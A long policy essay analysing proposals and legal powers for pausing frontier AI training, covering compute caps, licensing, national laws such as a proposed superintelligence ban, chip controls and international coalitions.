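Aguirre gives GPT-4 as an example of a system strong only in generality and AlphaFold as one strong only in intelligence, so both belong in RT-1. The leading agents of 2026 carry out long tasks across many fields, often at an expert's level, and would probably fall in RT-3. Aguirre designed that tier for AGI, but it would then apply to products already on sale. Their makers would have to guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, which nobody yet knows how to do for a general model.

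### One training run from application to shutdown

Training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about 145 days if the chips averaged 40 per cent of their top speed, since chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data. The run would pass ControlAI's 10²⁵ threshold on the third day, so the company would have to apply before starting it.

Licensing the release of a model would be closer to how other industries work than licensing its development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) set out both options and suggested conditions for a development licence, such as protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. Aguirre argues for acting before training because a company that has spent a fortune on a model will be under enormous pressure to use it, and because someone may steal or leak it before release.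 *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) bases its approach on drug approval and also calls for a safety case before development begins.

The data centre already has a compute licence and knows its customer. The company submits its plan for limiting risk, the intended uses and a shutdown procedure. Under Aguirre's system it must also name a tier, which it has to guess because the model doesn't exist yet. Miotti points out that scaling laws, the regularities developers rely on, predict that a larger model will be better overall but not which abilities it will gain. A safety case written before the run can describe the data, the security and the results from smaller models, and it can commit the company to stop if certain abilities appear, but it can't show that they won't appear.

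Most of the evidence would therefore have to come during training. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) expects national rules to include independent evaluations throughout a run, along with audits of data centres. In the *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a Cambridge research group, the developer trains in stages, sends checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model) to outside evaluators and logs them with the national regulator. If the regulator asked for a checkpoint at 10²⁵ FLOP and at every doubling after that, the developer would send six, the last on about day 93. The model would go untested for the final 52 days, when it is most capable. Testing at closer intervals would fix this but would cause more delays for a very expensive cluster.

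Refusing permission before a run starts does the company the least harm. Stopping the run on day 93 wastes three months of work, and officials are under much more pressure to accept a reassuring explanation. If the evaluators find a dangerous ability, the developer stops, reports to the regulator and issues an alert that other laboratories can learn from. If the developer refuses, ControlAI's board can order a shutdown and the regulator can withdraw the licences of the company and the data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation* adds that governments could stop a company that breaks the rules from building up a large stock of advanced chips. The checkpoint remains after the run stops, and someone who stole it could continue the training, so the power to delete systems matters as much as the power to stop them.

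Officials would depend on the company at every stage. According to *Who Can Say No?*, they need the company's access and expertise to understand what they see, and the people able to supervise have often worked for such a company or will later. Rules can reduce this dependence and make it visible, but they can't end it.

### How close the caps are to current models

Aguirre chose a training cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in March 2025 because it was more than anyone had used to train a model. A cluster of 100,000 H100s has a peak speed of about 10²⁰ FLOP per second, which equals his cap on the speed of running a model. It would reach the training cap in 116 days at full speed, or in about 289 days at 40 per cent of that speed.

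William Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, which allows a rough comparison with the cap. If the chips were H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity, training took at least 4 to 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, around half the cap. If they were newer chips twice as fast, it took at least 8 × 10²⁶ to 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and OpenAI may already have passed the cap. The estimate is too loose to establish whether it did, but it shows that a limit above every known model in early 2025 was within reach of a leading company by late 2026. Aguirre's request would now interrupt the largest laboratories' next generation of models, which was less clear when he wrote it.

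The cap on running speed is harder to apply. A popular chatbot may use more than 100,000 chips at busy times, but most of them are handling unrelated requests. Aguirre's definition counts only computing that could have affected a given output, so separate conversations should not be counted together, but a large group of agents that exchange messages should count as one system. Aguirre offers the cluster's total speed as an approximation, but an inspector who saw only that total couldn't tell separate conversations from cooperating agents.

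The number format matters here, as it does for the ceilings in the draft treaties. Aguirre equates 1,000 H100s with about 100 of Nvidia's later B200 chips, worth some $5 million. At that rate, 10,000 B200s costing about $500 million would reach the cap on running. But a B200 is ten times as fast as an H100 only if it uses shorter, less precise numbers than the 16-bit ones in the H100 figure. Aguirre wants the US standards agency to write a technical standard, which would have to specify the format, or companies could choose the one that gave the lowest count.

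Algorithmic progress will also weaken the caps. Aguirre cites a study that found the computing needed for a given image-recognition result fell by a factor of 2.5 a year. If language models improved at the same rate, 10²⁷ FLOP in October 2026 would achieve about what 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP achieved when he published. He expects regulators to lower the limit, and concedes that compute may eventually stop being a useful measure.

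### Getting the measures into law

ControlAI's method for getting such laws passed is the Direct Institutional Plan, which any citizen can follow. The first step is to write policies against superintelligence and the abilities that lead to it. The second is to inform everyone involved in the democratic process, from lawmakers and civil servants to journalists, and persuade them to take a position. ControlAI has drafted bills for Britain and the United States. Besides the licences and the prohibitions on dangerous abilities, it wants countries to ban the deliberate development of superintelligence. The prohibitions on dangerous abilities would still be needed, because a company could build a superintelligence unintentionally.

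After the pilot with British parliamentarians, ControlAI turned to the executive, a sensible step because the government controls most of the parliamentary timetable. There is some public support for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* cites two surveys in which 52 and 70 per cent of respondents favoured having a regulator approve certain AI systems in advance, though both date from 2023 or earlier and neither asked about a halt. Companies are a bigger obstacle than public opinion. Aguirre notes that most of them opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill he considers mild, while claiming to support reasonable regulation.

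Some of the opposition concerns who would have to comply. Giftson T (2025), in *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, found the licensing framework inequitable and several of its definitions vague. Provos, in *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat*, criticises a proposal by Anthropic that would cover developers above 10²⁵ FLOP if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. He argues that large companies already have the safety staff the law would require, while a well-funded challenger would become subject to the law just as it started to threaten them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) suggests regulating companies according to what they spend on AI research or computing, so that the rules also cover things like protecting secret algorithms and watching for sabotage by staff. This would spare small developers, but Provos's complaint about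 the challenger would still apply. ControlAI's training licence has no revenue or spending test, so a university that trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP would face the same application as OpenAI.

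## Legal powers to stop development at home

The licences that ControlAI and Aguirre propose need new laws. A government that wanted to stop a training run already under way would have to use existing laws, and none of the main AI jurisdictions has a statute designed to stop a run on the grounds that the model would be too capable. The nearest substitutes are laws for controlling factories, foreign transactions, exports and the sale of products. The speeds in the table are estimates based on how governments have used these powers before.

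| Jurisdiction | Nearest existing power | Speed | What would need a new law |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Defense Production Act orders covering computing facilities | Days to issue, with a court ruling possible within weeks | A general cap or licence for training |
| European Union | Commission restrictions on general-purpose models on the market | Months | Control over models that nobody has yet put on the market |
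| United Kingdom | Emergency regulations | Days, but they lapse within 30 days | A lasting cap |
| China | Direct instructions to companies | Days | Little in practice, though a published ban would be easier for other states to rely on |

### American powers written for other purposes

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to a legal power to stop AI development. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" to promote national defence. Officials could use it to reserve so much time on a cluster that no large training run would fit. A run at Aguirre's cap would take 289 days on 100,000 H100s, and reserving those chips for that long would cost about $1.4 billion at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. The government would need a defence use for the chips, because Congress wrote the Act to increase supply.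 Wilful disobedience carries at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, so a large company would worry more about a court injunction. Most of the Act's powers expire unless Congress renews them every few years.

President Biden's 2023 reporting requirement relied on a part of the Defense Production Act that lets officials demand information. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic supply its Claude models without the company's limits on military use, which would be nearly the opposite of a halt.

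Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the president can declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block transactions in which a foreigner has an interest. Violations carry up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury's restrictions on American investment in Chinese AI, in force since January 2025, are based on this law and use a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for some models. The law would be an awkward basis for stopping an American company, because a superintelligence being built in California is mainly a domestic threat, even if foreign investors and suppliers might provide the required foreign interest. The law also exempts "informational materials", and two federal courts relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok.

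Export control law lets the Commerce Department act quickly. In August 2022 it sent Nvidia a letter barring the company from selling its best chips to China without a licence. A January 2025 rule extended the controls to the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the Trump administration dropped it that May. Export controls apply to transfers, so they don't cover a company that trains a model in Texas and keeps it there. They could still restrict training indirectly, because showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States counts as an export. If Commerce put frontier training methods on the control list, laboratories would need licences for many of their researchers. That could badly disrupt a training run, but it would not stop one staffed by Americans.

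A federal agency can refuse to buy from a developer that exceeds a cap, but a company with enough private customers can accept the loss. The government also has less freedom to punish a company through procurement than to choose its suppliers. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A federal judge in California blocked the measure in March 2026 as probable retaliation for the company's public statements, while an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a parallel designation.

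### Testing Aguirre's request in court

The appendixes to Keep the Future Human name no statute for the request, and a plain request doesn't need one. But competitors that agreed with each other to comply might face antitrust claims, because they would be agreeing to limit what they produce. Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers a defence for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors and supervises. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic, and the agreement took months to set up. Section 708 is probably the best legal basis for the request as Aguirre wrote it, though a president would have to argue that a halt serves national defence.

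If a company refuses to stop, the president could order it to and cite the allocation power. In 1942 the War Production Board used a similar wartime power to close gold mines that weren't essential to the war, so that their workers and equipment could go elsewhere. A president could likewise argue that the company's chips are needed for defence work. The argument weakens if the order leaves the chips idle or bans only large training runs, because the order would then be regulating a technology instead of allocating a scarce resource.

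The company would argue that Congress never authorised a cap. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, it held that IEEPA doesn't authorise tariffs. The tariff ruling is less of a threat to a halt because IEEPA expressly lets presidents prohibit transactions but never mentions tariffs. IEEPA's requirement of a foreign threat would remain the bigger problem.

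Without a statute, the president would have only his constitutional powers, which were not enough for Harry Truman when he seized the steel mills during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1952, partly because Congress had considered giving presidents that power and had declined. If Congress voted down a bill to cap AI before a president acted, that vote could weaken his legal case in the same way.

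An order that reserved the chips for genuine defence work would have a fair chance of surviving in court, but one that only capped training would probably fail. Even an order that was eventually struck down could delay development. Truman's seizure of the steel mills lasted 55 days, about a fifth of a 289-day training run, but the tariffs stayed in force for about a year while the courts considered them. The length of the delay would depend largely on whether the first judge suspended the order during the case.

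Foreign companies would be easier to restrict. American export rules cover many chips produced abroad with American technology, including Nvidia chips made by TSMC, so the US government could cut off new supplies to a foreign laboratory that ignored the request to stop. It couldn't easily prevent the laboratory from using the chips it already had.

### Free speech and lost property

Developers would also raise constitutional objections to either an Act of Congress or a president's order. American appeals courts have treated computer code as a form of speech, so a developer could argue that the First Amendment protects training a model. The same courts allow more regulation of what code does than of what it expresses. A compute cap applies regardless of what a model will say, which should help the government, but a ban on models that can deceive people is closer to a rule about content. Another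 reason to prefer legislation to executive action is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), in which the Supreme Court deferred to Congress's judgement about national security and unanimously upheld a law forcing TikTok's sale or closure.

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property. The closest precedent is again the gold mines, whose owners sued for their losses and lost in the Supreme Court in 1958. Owners of AI chips would have a weaker case if they could still run existing models or rent the chips out. A company ordered to delete a model that cost billions would have a stronger case, although governments may sometimes destroy dangerous property without paying. In 1928 the court allowed Virginia to cut down diseased cedar trees to protect its apple orchards. Courts would have to decide whether that reasoning covers deleting a model because it might become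 dangerous.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Congress could remove most doubts about statutory authority. Senator Bernie Sanders's first bill, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would have let existing data centres keep training models. On 23 September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a much broader bill, which The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* lists as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

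The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines in two parts. According to the sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the definition covers AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, and AI able to destroy or disempower humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. A summary from earlier that month, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used "match or exceed" instead of "exceed". That wording would have banned the AGI that Aguirre wants to prevent. The later wording would allow a system that equalled people in every field, unless it met the second part of the definition or fell under the bill's separate ban on dangerous traits.

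The bill calls those traits "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) says they include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* also lists evading shutdown, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement. Many current models can produce a convincing lie on request, so a broad reading of "deceive" would ban ordinary assistants. Regulators would need to specify how a model must behave, and in what test, before anyone could comply.

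A pause would apply to "advanced" AI, generally meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes integer operations because developers could otherwise stay under the threshold by doing some of the arithmetic in integers. The new department's secretary would adjust this threshold each year. Until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system or deploy an unreleased one. Read literally, the pause would also stop a company from retraining a released model to fix a safety fault.

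Afterwards, companies would submit plans before development and obtain approval before release. A new Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, with a scientific advisory board, could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Company decision-makers, and individuals with no company behind them, could face up to 20 years in prison for reckless violations, while other employees could face a ten-year ban from the industry. A company could lose its authorisation to operate, forfeit assets and intellectual property, and be forced to dissolve. The sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. However, it is easier to show a jury that something is a nuclear weapon than that an AI exceeds people across "most domains",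 a threshold on which experts disagree. American courts strike down criminal laws that don't give fair notice of what they forbid. The compute threshold would probably survive such a challenge, but some of the precursor traits might not.

Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) lists an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer, who was speaking for himself, among the bill's supporters. The Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group that wants an enforceable deal with China, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach". Casar acknowledged that some opponents reject a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill's only response to that objection is to direct the government to seek an agreement, and the domestic pause would not depend on reaching one.

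Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, according to HK01, which changed the bill's prospects. The next day Ansari urged her party to make the pause a priority from the first day of the new session. The bill was still in committee in November, and bills that haven't passed lapse when the old Congress ends in early January 2027. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to revive his bill in the new Congress. Trump could veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

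Even if the bill became law, a president who opposed the pause could end it by appointing a secretary who would quickly issue weak rules. A president who neglected the department could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty. Even an administration that wanted good rules might need years to write them. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, notes that four years after Congress passed a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

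### Reporting laws and voluntary tests

Existing US measures are much milder. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary process in which developers share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company can decline and keep training. The Standard reports that the administration's policy, in Executive Order 14409, rules out compulsory licences for new models.

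California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 are similar laws. None of the three limits capability or compute, so a developer that honestly discloses a dangerous plan may have met most of its duties.

The companies' own proposals lie between these laws and a ban. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 would require a federal evaluation before release, but Khan points out that the evaluator couldn't block a model and that the developer could release it if the evaluation missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal would let the government block or reverse a release. Both focus on deployment, so neither would do much about a model that is dangerous while still inside the company. OpenAI would also have federal law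 replace the state rules. Khan warns that Congress could end the state protections before the federal tests exist to replace them.

### Europe, Britain and China

The European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models in August 2026. Under the AI Act it can demand documents, evaluate a model and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with their duties.

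The EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so the European Commission can't simply order a company to end a training run. The Commission may still learn of a run before training finishes, because a provider must notify it within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It could then warn that it would restrict the model on release, and a company that depended on European customers might change its plans. The warning would have less effect on a laboratory that used its best model only for its own research.

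A European cap on development would need a new law, which would probably take years. The member states can act faster in an economic emergency. In 2022 they took 16 days to adopt a regulation to cut gas use after the Commission proposed it. Lawyers would argue over whether a dangerous training run qualifies as an economic emergency under the EU treaties.

Britain has no law for stopping a training run. Ministers could try the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, which permits emergency regulations against a serious threat to human welfare or security. The regulations need Parliament's approval within seven days and lapse after 30 days at most, although ministers can make new ones. Parliament could also pass a new Act, which British courts couldn't strike down. This might be almost as quick, since the Coronavirus Act 2020 passed within a week of its introduction.

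China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public and exempt research that stays inside a company or institute, so on paper they leave the same gap as the European law. In practice, the leadership has less need of a statute to stop development. In July 2021, one policy document ended most for-profit tutoring in school subjects, a multibillion-dollar industry, and the companies had no realistic prospect of overturning it in court. Beijing could stop a training run as abruptly and easily let it resume, without announcing either decision.

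## Between national bans and a treaty: relocation and coalition building

A developer whose government stops a training run may try to finish it abroad. Aguirre treats prohibited AI as an international matter because a company can generally avoid a local ban by moving. Moving work, people or chips to a country with weaker rules is called regulatory arbitrage. AI companies already do this, but so far mostly in response to export and investment rules, because no government has yet capped training.

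### What can move

A company can register in a new country within weeks, but the government of its old country may keep some power over it. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025 after the US Treasury questioned an American firm's investment in it. Meta agreed to buy Manus that December. The Chinese government reviewed the sale and in April 2026 ordered the parties to undo it. Manus had formally left China, but its founders were Chinese citizens and its engineers had done the early work there.

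Researchers need visas and often have families, so they move more slowly. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people could contribute to the research they want to restrict, so a small group could make a real difference to a laboratory in a country without a ban. Governments can respond with rules that apply to their citizens abroad. In October 2022 the United States forbade Americans, wherever they lived, to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, and the Dutch firm ASML told its American staff to stop serving Chinese customers. Such a rule doesn't cover everyone a laboratory employs. It wouldn't apply to a Canadian who leaves a Californian company for Dubai.

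Renting chips in another country is easier than moving there. American export law covers selling chips to foreign buyers but mostly doesn't cover renting them computing time. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia to train a model on about 300 rented servers containing Nvidia chips subject to American export controls. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under those controls.

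Chips are easier to control, because few companies sell them and a large training run needs thousands of them. Since 2023, American licensing rules have covered any buyer whose parent company is based in China, even if the buyer itself is elsewhere. But smuggling continues. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The upper end exceeds the number of chips in the cluster used to train GPT-6 Astra, though the smuggled chips would have gone to many different buyers.

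Model weights are files, so they can be sent anywhere quickly. They are easier to restrict while a single company holds them and customers can only send requests to that company. According to Persuasion, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, and the company had to disable both. Such an order could not have withdrawn an open-weight model, because other people would already have had copies of the weights.

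### One laboratory and two countries

Suppose a laboratory plans the same 145-day run as in the licensing example, using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s. Its government, the home state, adopts a ceiling far below that. A second government, the host, offers land and electricity and sets no ceiling. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so the chips alone would cost about $3.1 billion.

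| Control | Does it stop the run? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Home ban on training within the country | No | The training takes place abroad |
| Home ban that also covers subsidiaries and citizens | It stops the existing company | Foreign staff and investors could start a new company in the host |
| Limits on chip sales to the host | Yes, if the host has no large cluster yet | Too few companies make the chips for the host to replace them |
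| Duties on cloud providers | Only if the provider is subject to a government with a ban | A local provider can ignore them |
| Controls on exporting weights | No | The new model starts from scratch, though the laboratory loses the use of its older models |
| Ban on importing the finished service | No | The laboratory loses customers but can sell elsewhere or use the model itself |

Limits on chip sales are the most effective measure, but they have to come early. If the host already had 100,000 suitable chips, suppliers could refuse only replacements and spare parts, and the training run would end long before the chips wore out. A coalition would therefore have to restrict sales to countries that had done nothing wrong. That is diplomatically difficult, and the United States has recently moved toward allowing such sales. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised two state-backed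 companies, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Each purchase could provide about as much computing power as 80,000 H100s.

Chip limits would do much less to stop a small training run. A run just above MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 29 days on 1,000 H100s working at 40 per cent of their top speed, and those chips would cost about $31 million. Clusters of that size are common, so a low ceiling gives more protection inside the coalition but is easier to escape by moving outside it. The model would be far behind the leaders. But at MIRI's estimate of threefold algorithmic progress a year, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 would train a model about as capable as 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP did in 2022, which is four times the compute used to train GPT-4. The danger from small relocated runs would grow each year if research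 outside the coalition continued.

### How MIRI's coalition would grow

Countries that refused to join would still benefit from a working halt, so the founders have to offer something they can withhold from outsiders. MIRI proposes offering access to the coalition's supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses, along with technical help for poorer countries. The founders would pay for most of the early monitoring, because smaller countries have less intelligence capacity and the expense would be a greater burden on their economies. This could encourage some governments to wait until others had paid.

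Countries outside the coalition would get no advanced chips or chipmaking equipment, and the stock they already had would wear out and become obsolete. MIRI also proposes that members ban AI services developed outside the coalition, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-destroying chemicals with countries that stayed out. The ban would protect members' own companies, which would otherwise lose customers to firms with lower safety costs and might lobby their governments to leave. Countries that pursued superintelligence anyway would face sanctions and, in extreme cases, sabotage.

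To stop members from sending forbidden research abroad, the agreement would prohibit their citizens and companies from funding, hosting, teaching or equipping it anywhere. A researcher who moved to a non-member state to do the work would risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to take up safer research, which would make them more expensive for laboratories outside the coalition to hire. A member that wanted to leave would have to spend 12 months helping to disable its large clusters, and the coalition could still act against it if it raced to build superintelligence.

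MIRI wants the coalition to have at least as many members as the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has 191 according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nuclear history is only partly encouraging. France and China did not join the treaty until 1992, 22 years after it took effect, and India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out and built nuclear weapons. MIRI cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how countries can respond when a state pursues a dangerous technology. Sanctions badly damaged North Korea's economy, but the country still has nuclear weapons. The world has so far survived a few nuclear holdouts, but MIRI believes a single careless superintelligence project could kill everyone. If that is right, the coalition has to do better than the nuclear regime.

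Defensive alliances are another possible model, since former enemies have joined them. West Germany entered NATO in 1955, ten years after the Second World War, and agreed not to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons on its territory. In return it got protection against the Soviet Union. Members of a halt would make a similar exchange, each giving up a weapon for safety from the same weapon in other hands. But West Germany's leaders had no doubt about the Soviet threat, and many governments don't yet believe that superintelligence is dangerous.

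Membership would also give most countries little say. MIRI's proposed Executive Council would begin with the United States and China, and other countries with significant power or leverage over AI might join later. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it could change the rules quickly. A government asked to close its own AI laboratories might reasonably want a vote on when they could reopen, and the Netherlands or Taiwan could demand a vote in exchange for controlling its part of the chip supply.

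### Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Its signatories would sell advanced AI chips in large quantities only to states that followed the safeguards of an international AI agency. The agreement is modeled on Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries may not export nuclear material to states without international safeguards. Companies in states that followed the AI agency's safeguards could continue to train the largest models under supervision, so membership would be worth more than in a halt, where the chips would mostly run existing models.

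Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Governments give each advanced chip an identity number and record its owners. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers document every transfer, and auditors make random checks to find where chips go missing.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
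4. Members withhold chips from countries outside the agency's system.

The first three phases would strengthen existing export controls even if governments never agreed on the fourth. Only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part at first, because their companies dominate the supply chain. Belfield expects these countries to cooperate because none of them would want to supply a "compute haven", a country that attracts AI developers with weak rules. The controls would affect few other buyers, since they would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

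Belfield also argues that countries can't stockpile advanced chips, because new generations soon make them obsolete. Obsolescence matters to a company trying to keep up with its competitors, but a compute haven trying to reach a fixed, dangerous level of ability could keep using old chips, and better algorithms would make them more useful each year. Belfield concedes that his proposal would be much weaker if algorithms improve a lot or if developers learn to spread training over many sites.

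He also warns that controls encourage smuggling and give countries a reason to develop their own chips. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the agreement could seem to divide privileged states from the rest, and he expected large importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent it. China could see the agreement as hostile, although, unlike the export controls of 2024, it would give Chinese buyers a way to regain access to chips.

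American policy has since moved away from the proposal. The Gulf orders rested on deals with individual governments, and in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China in return for a quarter of the revenue. Belfield's agreement needs Washington to use chips as a reward for safe conduct, but a buyer who can get them through a trade deal has little reason to accept inspections. If Washington changed its policy, a coalition could use the same system to impose a halt by lowering the limit on training in certified countries.

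### Middle powers and conditions on market access

Other proposals begin with the middle powers, a loose term for countries less powerful than the United States and China. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr's argument that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil and South Africa, together with the European Union's members, should let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept testing before release and independent audits. The countries would also share testing facilities and incident reports. LaForge and Orr hope to have common red lines ready for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

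The Lowy Institute's *The quiet regionalisation of AI governance* (2026) recommends using trade agreements to make such conditions binding. Singapore and Australia already have binding rules on data in their digital trade agreement, and South-East Asian countries are adding AI provisions to a regional one. A government that breaks these rules can lose trade benefits, which is more than it risks by ignoring a summit communiqué. Countries could also join without first deciding which of them count as democracies, a problem for Dario Amodei's proposed alliance of democracies. But if each region wrote its own standards, companies would have to comply with several sets of rules.

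Market access has influenced AI companies before, though only in modest ways. Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later after adding privacy notices and age checks. In 2024 Meta withheld some models from the European Union and complained about unpredictable regulation. Neither company changed what it trained. Like other rules on release, conditions on market access don't cover models that developers use only in-house.

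Diplomats have moved quickly in recent months, but mostly on testing and transparency. In the President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called on companies to accept mandatory testing and independent evaluation. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when AI crosses a capability threshold. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that the statement did not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

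France followed on 9 November with the Paris Call. Arab48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) lists six signatory states: France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain. All but France had backed the September call. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, but the United States didn't sign. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral did. The text asks developers to create ways to shut down their models. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the call lacked teeth. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's communiqué included no timetable or penalties.

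### A coalition without Washington or Beijing

Few of the training runs targeted by the plans take place in middle powers. *Capability club*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations think tank, reports that the United States and China host around 90 per cent of the world's supercomputing capacity. In 2024 they released 73 cutting-edge models, compared with 13 from everywhere else. Even if every other country banned large training runs, most frontier development would continue.

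The middle powers have more influence over chips. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, and two South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips need. If these countries stopped selling to anyone who trained models above a ceiling, they could slow American and Chinese developers considerably. The effect would take years, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Of these countries, only the Netherlands has so far signed either of the autumn's declarations. Taiwan isn't a UN member, so the institution proposed in September would need a special arrangement to include it.

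Chip-producing countries would also face retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports of the company's products, European carmakers warned of shortages, and the Dutch suspended their order in November. A dispute with Washington could be worse for Taiwan or South Korea, which both depend on American military support. ASML's machines contain American components, so the US government could pressure the company directly.

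| Coalition | What it could do | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| The September signatories | Test models before sale, share incident reports, withhold Dutch machines | Training in the United States and China |
| The same countries with Taiwan, Japan and South Korea | Cut off most new advanced chips | Training on chips already installed, and Chinese chipmaking |
| The United States and its allies | Cap the largest American developers and restrict chip sales abroad | Training in China, at a slower pace if chip controls held |
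| The United States, China and the main chip producers | Stop nearly all known frontier training | Covert projects and small runs elsewhere |

Some advocates want middle powers to sign a binding treaty anyway. It would take effect once its members had at least a fifth of the world's economic output and a fifth of its population, and then impose growing trade penalties on countries that crossed agreed limits. The population test would be harder to meet, since the 20 countries behind the September call have about 6 per cent of the world's people. The European Union and India together would just pass both tests, so India's decision would matter more than that of any other middle power. Even if the treaty took effect, a superpower that expected superintelligence to give it a lasting advantage might accept the trade losses.

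Many middle powers could also use their influence for other purposes. ECFR wants them to develop advanced AI together so that they depend less on the superpowers. Brookings recommends a modest joint effort that preserves their choice of suppliers and avoids confrontation. Forethought, a research group, discusses a deal in which allies keep supplying chips to the United States and receive access to its best models. A country that accepted that deal could not also withhold its chips to stop frontier AI. Leicht, a critic of current safety advocacy, argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* for a shift from global governance to national interests. His advice makes sense if middle powers can't affect the race. But if a crisis suddenly made Washington or Beijing willing to negotiate, it would prove a serious mistake, because governments would have done little to prepare.

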